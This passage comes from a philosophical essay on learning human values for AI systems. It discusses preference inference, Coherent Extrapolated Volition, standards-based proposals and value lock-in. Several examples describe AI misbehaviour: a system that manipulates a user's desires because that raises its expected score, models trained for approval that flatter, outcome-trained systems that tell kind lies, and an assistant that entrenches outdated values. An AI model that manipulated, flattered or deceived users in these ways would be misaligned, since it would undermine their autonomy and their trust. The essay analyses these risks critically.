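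### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose a system watches Hugo at work and sees that whenever he hears an embarrassing story about his colleague, he passes it on. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why this behaviour can't establish by itself that he prefers passing the stories on to keeping them to himself.

They describe a person by a reward function, which says how much he wants each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns what he wants into what he does. The planner includes all his skill, biases and irrationality. The system observes only the resulting behaviour, and several combinations of reward function and planner would produce Hugo's behaviour.

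| What Hugo wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| A scores 1, B scores 0 | He takes the option with the higher score | A |
| A scores 0, B scores 1 | He takes the option with the lower score | A |
| A and B both score 0 | He does A whatever the scores are | A |

In the second row, Hugo wants to protect his colleague and always does the opposite. Nobody would believe this explanation, but it fits everything he does.

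In general, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because we can always imagine a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour anyway. Further observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system can predict what the person would do in every situation.

A system that can't rule out any reward function also can't play safe. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about a policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available policy. Whatever the system does, the person might have a reward function on which its regret is at least half the greatest possible.

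When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, and a system could do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the reversed explanation of Hugo is hardly any more complex than the sensible one. To write it, a programmer would take the sensible program, add an instruction that changes the sign of every score, and add another that makes the planner prefer low scores to high ones. The first instruction turns *u* into −*u*, as before, and the second cancels the effect on Hugo's behaviour.

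Some silly explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one. Any explanation has to generate all of Hugo's behaviour, and the claim that he wants nothing and just acts this way adds almost nothing to a description of that behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to include the size of each of his biases. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A complete account of their preferences would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

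Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the reversed and silly explanations for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex. Their main evidence is that judgements about which choices are irrational differ between cultures and between people, and that one person's judgements may change after she hears an argument. An explanation that labels some choices as mistakes therefore contains information about whoever did the labelling.

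### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison is a little misleading, because the system has to infer what Hugo wants from how he behaves, and both are facts about him.

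An example in their appendix supports this. Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. If Alice wants money, she may call his bet because the cards make four tens unlikely. If she wants to seduce him by flattering him with a big win, she may call because his confidence suggests that he has four tens. She is rational and calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs, so someone who could inspect it might be able to tell what she wants.

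The inspector would need to know which parts of the process represent the cards and which represent Bob, but the parts of a brain aren't labelled with what they represent. We could also watch Alice in other games, especially ones where she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann think we already make many assumptions when we interpret other people this way. Still, neither method requires us to judge whether money is more worth wanting than Bob.

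Many of the assumptions a system could use are non-normative in the sense that matters to a desire-based theory, because they aren't about what is worth wanting. The most common is that people usually choose what they prefer but make random errors. In the standard version, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to *e* raised to its value to her. If one of two options is worth 1 point more than the other, she chooses it about 73% of the time. This assumption rules out the possibility that Hugo always does the opposite of what he wants.

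Real mistakes aren't random, though. Suppose a man trying to quit smoking accepts nine of every ten cigarettes people offer him. Since *e* to the power of 2.2 is about 9, the standard formula implies that smoking is worth 2.2 points more to him than refusing. The longer he fails to quit, the more confident the system will become that he loves to smoke.

Researchers can instead build in particular biases, such as a tendency to give too much weight to the near future, and have the system estimate a person's biases and preferences together. The claim that people favour the near future is psychological, but it is harder to say whether this is a *bias*. A woman who takes £50 now over £100 next year might be giving in to temptation, or she might not care much about next year, like a mild version of Parfit's man who is indifferent to his future agony. If the developer decides that she ought to care,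 the assumption that she is biased is normative after all.

The system could also use what people say about their own mistakes. If Harriet spreads a story about her co-worker and then says she wishes she hadn't, the system might count this as a lapse. This relies on Harriet's standard rather than the developer's, although the system still has to assume she is sincere. Hugo would say he meant what he said, so the system would have no such evidence of a lapse in his case.

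A developer might have the system assume that nobody really wants other people to suffer. As a statistical claim about human beings, this is non-normative and may often lead to the right answer, but it would be wrong about Hugo. If the system kept the assumption however much contrary evidence Hugo provided, on the grounds that cruelty isn't worth wanting, the developer would have built in a substantive standard and disguised it as a theory of Hugo's psychology.

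Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. They mention one promising attempt, in which the system first assumes that errors are random, then adjusts its model of the planner to fit someone who makes systematic errors.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise a related difficulty about asking people directly. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, they point out that there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask a person to make, so someone has to choose a few. An interviewer who wants to know whether a woman values integrity has to ask about cases such as telling the truth when it would be unkind, and will think of asking only if he already understands what integrity is. The paper concludes that nobody can learn values from preferences without a substantive theory of value. That seems too strong if it means a theory of what is worth valuing.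 An interviewer can understand what Hugo gets out of domination, and ask him good questions about it, while thinking domination worthless.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Even if an AI system could read everyone's desires correctly, its developers would still have to decide whether it should serve those desires as they are. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", and then act on the result. It should act only where the resulting wishes converge and cohere, and it should idealise people's wishes in the way they themselves want.

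Yudkowsky illustrates "knew more" with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that giving Fred box A wouldn't be helping him. Knowing more would correct Fred's belief about means, as telling Williams's drinker about the petrol would, and even Hubin could accept that correction.

Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" with a man who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. This too only improves his means. But Yudkowsky extends the phrase to thinking with more neurons and more computing power, which brings it closer to Carlsmith's adviser with a brain the size of a galaxy.

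Yudkowsky saw the danger and introduced a measure he called distance. An idealised wish is at a short distance if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, at a medium distance if she would need a long education first, and at a long distance if she would find it incomprehensible. He suggested that distant selves should find it easier to veto things than to demand them. If our unimaginably distant selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that may be no reason to fill our lives with it. But it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have. (By the end of the essay, he was less sure that such rules belonged in the initial design.)

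This is a sensible way to treat an adviser whom one can neither understand nor dismiss. But someone who thinks the adviser's wishes *make* things good can't justify it, because they have no grounds for trusting the adviser's warnings more than the adviser's recommendations.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" applies the person's own standard, and Yudkowsky's example of it is close to Harriet's case. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had wanted. So Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense. The same reasoning excludes Harriet's malice. It doesn't exclude Hugo's, because he doesn't wish to be different.

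Yudkowsky includes the phrase "had grown up farther together" because he wants the system to predict how people would influence one another, rather than what they would become if they did all their thinking alone. He wants this partly to include the social forces that contribute to "niceness". He adds that the process might ignore some influences, such as the most appealing trashy television. Choosing which influences to include raises the same problem as choosing a route to full information. If the system includes a social influence because it makes people nicer, it is using a substantive standard. Yudkowsky would answer that people's own wishes should determine which influences to include, but a society of Hugos might choose the ones that toughen people up.

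Yudkowsky wants desires to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so Fred's own wishes determine which of his desires the system takes into account. Yudkowsky sees that this could become circular. We can't find out what an unknown word like "flongy" means by asking what we would mean by it if we were flongier. He therefore starts from people as they are, asks what they would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and lets those wiser selves revise the definition. This gradual process resembles Christiano's small steps and has the same weakness.

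It also has to start with a procedure that somebody wrote. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting procedures might lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and says he would accept any result that gave people a good place to live. An engineer can accept this more easily than a philosopher who wants to know which result is right.

Yudkowsky says that his proposal has no moral authority and that people needn't change their opinions to agree with it. Elsewhere, he says that the right answer to a moral question is whatever he would answer if he knew more, thought faster and so on, which sounds more like a definition. If the proposal is only a way of deciding what a powerful machine should do, several objections to idealised-preference theories are much weaker. Sobel's worry that nobody could remember and compare every life accurately matters less if the system needs only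 a rough estimate. Yudkowsky would be content to learn, for example, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. The designer also needn't decide whether idealised wishes ground value or only track it.

### When wishes have to cohere between people

So far, coherence has been a relation between one person's attitudes, but Yudkowsky also requires it between people. The system acts only where many people's idealised wishes strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them. It weighs the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also wants blocking an action to be easier than approving one.

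He gives a reason to expect decent wishes to survive this process. People on opposite sides of a conflict hate each other, so their wishes cancel out, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. This is ingenious, and it might deal with Hugo's wish that his colleague suffer, since she strongly wishes not to and probably nobody else strongly wishes that she should.

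But hatreds cancel only if they have different targets. When a whole town hates the same family, the townspeople's wishes cohere very well, and only the family objects. The rule that blocking should be easier offers the family some protection, but Yudkowsky doesn't give the numbers that would determine how much. He also says a wish should count for more if the person holding it has a more settled philosophy. A neighbour who half pities the family and half enjoys their troubles would then have less influence than someone like Hugo, who has made up his mind.

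Yudkowsky accepts that his proposal doesn't rule out the worst case. If only 20% of people turned out to be nice, the other 80% might agree on a rule that lets anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He doubts that most people have no wish to be better, but calls his evidence for this worthless.

He won't let the programmers rewrite people's wishes to get a better result, because he thinks that would amount to taking over the world. But they may refuse to go ahead, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and says yes or no. As he puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the first attempt fails, he would allow a couple more, and he suggests, among other options, starting from an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism.

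The Last Judge accepts or rejects the outcome as a whole. If he rejects it because it is cruel, he is applying a substantive standard that the idealised majority doesn't accept. Yudkowsky replies to pessimists that anyone who calls humanity rotten must be comparing it with an image of something better, and that this image also came from a human mind, so the system can extrapolate it. That reply works well for Harriet, who has the image in her own mind, but it doesn't help if most people are like Hugo, who doesn't have it himself.

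In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object to the search for agreement itself. They cite Yudkowsky's essay when rejecting the idea that a society has some deep objective that everyone's better self would endorse, so that all disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding. This isn't an entirely fair description of Yudkowsky's view. He says that the system mustn't force wishes to cohere, and that it should stop if humanity turns out not to want anything in the relevant sense.

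Leibo and colleagues' positive view addresses the case in which his system would switch itself off. They think societies work despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because people have ways of settling conflicts and a shared sense of what is appropriate in different settings. A chatbot that helps someone write comedy should behave differently from one in a kindergarten, and we can see this without discovering humanity's ideal preferences. Leibo and colleagues admit that this shared sense can also keep bad practices going. For example, the townspeople may all think it appropriate to shun the family.

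### Do AI systems get better as their values cohere?

AI systems may have something like values of their own. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that large language models appear to develop more coherent values as they become more capable. If coherence made values better, this would be reassuring, because the most capable models would tend to have the best values without anyone's help.

The observation doesn't support that conclusion, because a model whose preferences fit a utility function *u* is exactly as coherent as one whose preferences fit −*u*. If a model becomes more coherent, researchers may have a more stable outlook to measure, but they still have to look at what it favours. Greater coherence could even make things worse, since a model with some cruel preferences might pursue them more consistently. Hugo, for example, lost his kindness to the trainee when his outlook became more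 unified.

*Utility Engineering* proposes that researchers both analyse the values that emerge in models and learn to control them, and it warns against putting off the question of which values an AI should have. Someone therefore has to answer that question without relying on coherence alone. The word "values" also calls for caution. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to any agent, so anyone who infers a model's values from its choices has to assume something about how it chooses.

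### Standards in place of preferences

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose that AI systems rely on something other than preferences, or on more than preferences. They argue for research programmes, and none shows by experiment that its approach would work better.

Edelman and colleagues criticise what they call preferentist models, which represent people by rankings that only have to satisfy rules such as transitivity. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, her ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or pressured by others. Economists and philosophers have tried to repair such models by excluding choices made while addicted, correcting for biases or counting preferences about preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair depends on "external normative judgments", and they ask what counts as full information.

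They are right that we can't answer that question with a ranking. But the answer can sometimes come from the person's own aims, which can make a fact relevant, as with the petrol. Their criticism has more force when applied to how the facts are presented, because those aims may not determine that. A developer who chooses a vivid presentation is deciding which influences on people's desires to allow.

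Edelman and colleagues would replace rankings with "thick" models of value, which also record why people care about things and how their values support one another. An assistant asked for help with health might work out that the user means vitality and joy, not living as long as possible. They compare such a model to a grammar because it limits what can count as a value without prescribing which values to have.

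Hugo is a good test of whether the grammar is neutral. He can explain what he sees in his colleague's suffering, and his desire for it fits with his admiration for people who crush their rivals, so the desire has the structure of a value. But Edelman and colleagues also want their models to pick out what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love, responsibility and community. If Hugo's desire fails because most people wouldn't recognise it, their opinion excludes it rather than its structure. Edelman and colleagues also separate values from tastes. That may be useful to a designer, but a desire-based theorist would want the system to count tastes too, such as the man's preference for flannel pyjamas.

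Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, are more willing to overrule people. They want developers to build AI systems that aim to be competent and never violate constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those constraints, systems can reflect different values. For instance, an assistant may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial.

The evidence Kazeev and Phan cite gives some support to the floor. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but they tend to reward answers that agree with them, so models trained for approval learn to flatter. Training for good outcomes instead doesn't solve the problem. A patient with inflated confidence in a treatment may be more likely to stick to it, so a system trained only for good outcomes would learn to tell kind lies. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the system may do,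 and don't weigh it against the benefits of lying.

Kazeev and Phan offer two justifications for the floor. One is that it puts into practice what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with, which makes it sound like an idealised preference. The other is that each part of the floor depends on something outside people's preferences, such as whether a claim is true. The two justifications conflict when a lonely man thinks it over carefully and still wants a companion that tells him comforting lies. Since they call the floor non-negotiable, Kazeev and Phan would presumably refuse him, in which case his aspirations don't justify it.

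The floor works as a filter, but it isn't aimed specifically at cruelty. Hugo could ask for help with a performance review that is accurate, honest and legal but designed to humiliate his colleague. Kazeev and Phan say that systems should keep their existing safeguards against lawful but harmful requests, though those safeguards need a standard of their own.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow normative standards that everyone with a stake in them has negotiated. According to Smart and colleagues' summary, Tan Zhi-Xuan's group rejects three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that training a system on preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

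Under this proposal, Hugo's assistant can refuse to help him hurt his colleague, because she has a stake in how it behaves and would hardly agree to a standard that allowed it to help. It can do so without claiming that he doesn't really want her to suffer or that her suffering wouldn't benefit him. Harsanyi similarly excluded sadistic preferences from social utility but not from his account of a person's own good.

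Kazeev and Phan object that a negotiation may endorse bad values if the participants hold them. The standards it produces also depend on who takes part and how much power they have. If we describe an ideal negotiation among fair and well-informed people, we have to say what makes it ideal, which is the idealiser's original problem applied to a group.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but without imposing any particular ideal of a good life. In their view, users should stay in charge of their own lives, and a user who wants a system that simply follows instructions may have one. The paper distinguishes guidance that a user has consented to, where she authorises the system to bring her actions into line with her higher-order goals, from guidance towards goals that somebody else has set.

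Harriet could therefore ask an assistant to point out when she is being spiteful. This respects her own standard and doesn't require anyone to predict what an ideal Harriet would want. Nor does anyone else have to explain why her wish to be kinder should overrule her malice, because she settles that herself when she chooses the setting. She might turn the setting off the next time she is angry, and the system would then have to decide whether to follow her earlier instruction or her current one. Hugo could ask for help in becoming more ruthless. Laukkonen and colleagues also require systems to be safe and cooperative, which might lead an assistant to refuse him, but that requirement wouldn't come from Hugo's higher-order goals.

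### When the system changes the person

All these proposals treat people's values as something for the system to discover or respect, but a system that acts in the world can also change them. Armstrong and Mindermann show how even a system that is nearly certain what someone wants could have an incentive to change what that person wants.

Suppose a woman wants to finish a novel. If an AI system helps her without changing what she wants, it can expect a score of 10 by her present wants. It could instead manipulate her into wanting only to watch a blinking light, which is easy to arrange and would satisfy her new desire every second. That outcome scores only 5 by her present wants. But the system assigns a 2% probability to the possibility that whatever she comes to want will count as what she really wants, in which case the outcome scores 1,000. The expected score for manipulating her is 0.02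 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 5 = 24.9, so a system that maximises its expected score will manipulate her.

A developer could tell the system to ignore any desires it has created. That would protect the woman from the blinking light, but the system would also ignore the love of music she acquired from its excellent piano lessons. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides someone's preferences if it puts her in a situation where her actions score badly on her reward function. They admit this has an odd consequence, because without a neutral starting point, a system that fails to make an imperfectly rational person fully rational also counts as overriding her preferences. A system that serves her preferences as well as possible might then take control away from her.

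Influence can also be gradual and unintended. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model and simulations, not with data about real people. In the model, a user has values V, her assistant has an estimate M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve her best in present circumstances. If we leave out the effects of her friends and of random experimentation, the rules for each step are:

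> new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)
>
> new M = M + λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of her with strength α. Experience pulls her towards E with strength w, and the assistant updates its picture at a rate λ. If circumstances change steadily, so that E moves by 1 at each step, it follows from these rules that her values will eventually trail behind E by (1 + α/λ)/w. With w at 0.5, the results look like this:

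| Assistant's influence (α) | How fast it updates (λ) | How far her values trail behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 |

An assistant that keeps acting on an old picture of its user can therefore keep her values from developing. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in and recommend systems that adapt. She may not notice the problem, because in their model she relies on the assistant more when its picture of her matches her values, even if both are out of date. She would appear satisfied, and the assistant would score well if its success were measured by her preferences.

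Her values can count as out of date in the model only because E comes from outside them. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that E is morally right, and they note that people sometimes have a duty to resist social change. If an office began to reward people for crushing their rivals, E would move towards Hugo's values. An assistant that kept reminding a kind woman there of what she used to care about would lower her score in the model, but it would be helping her by her own present standards.
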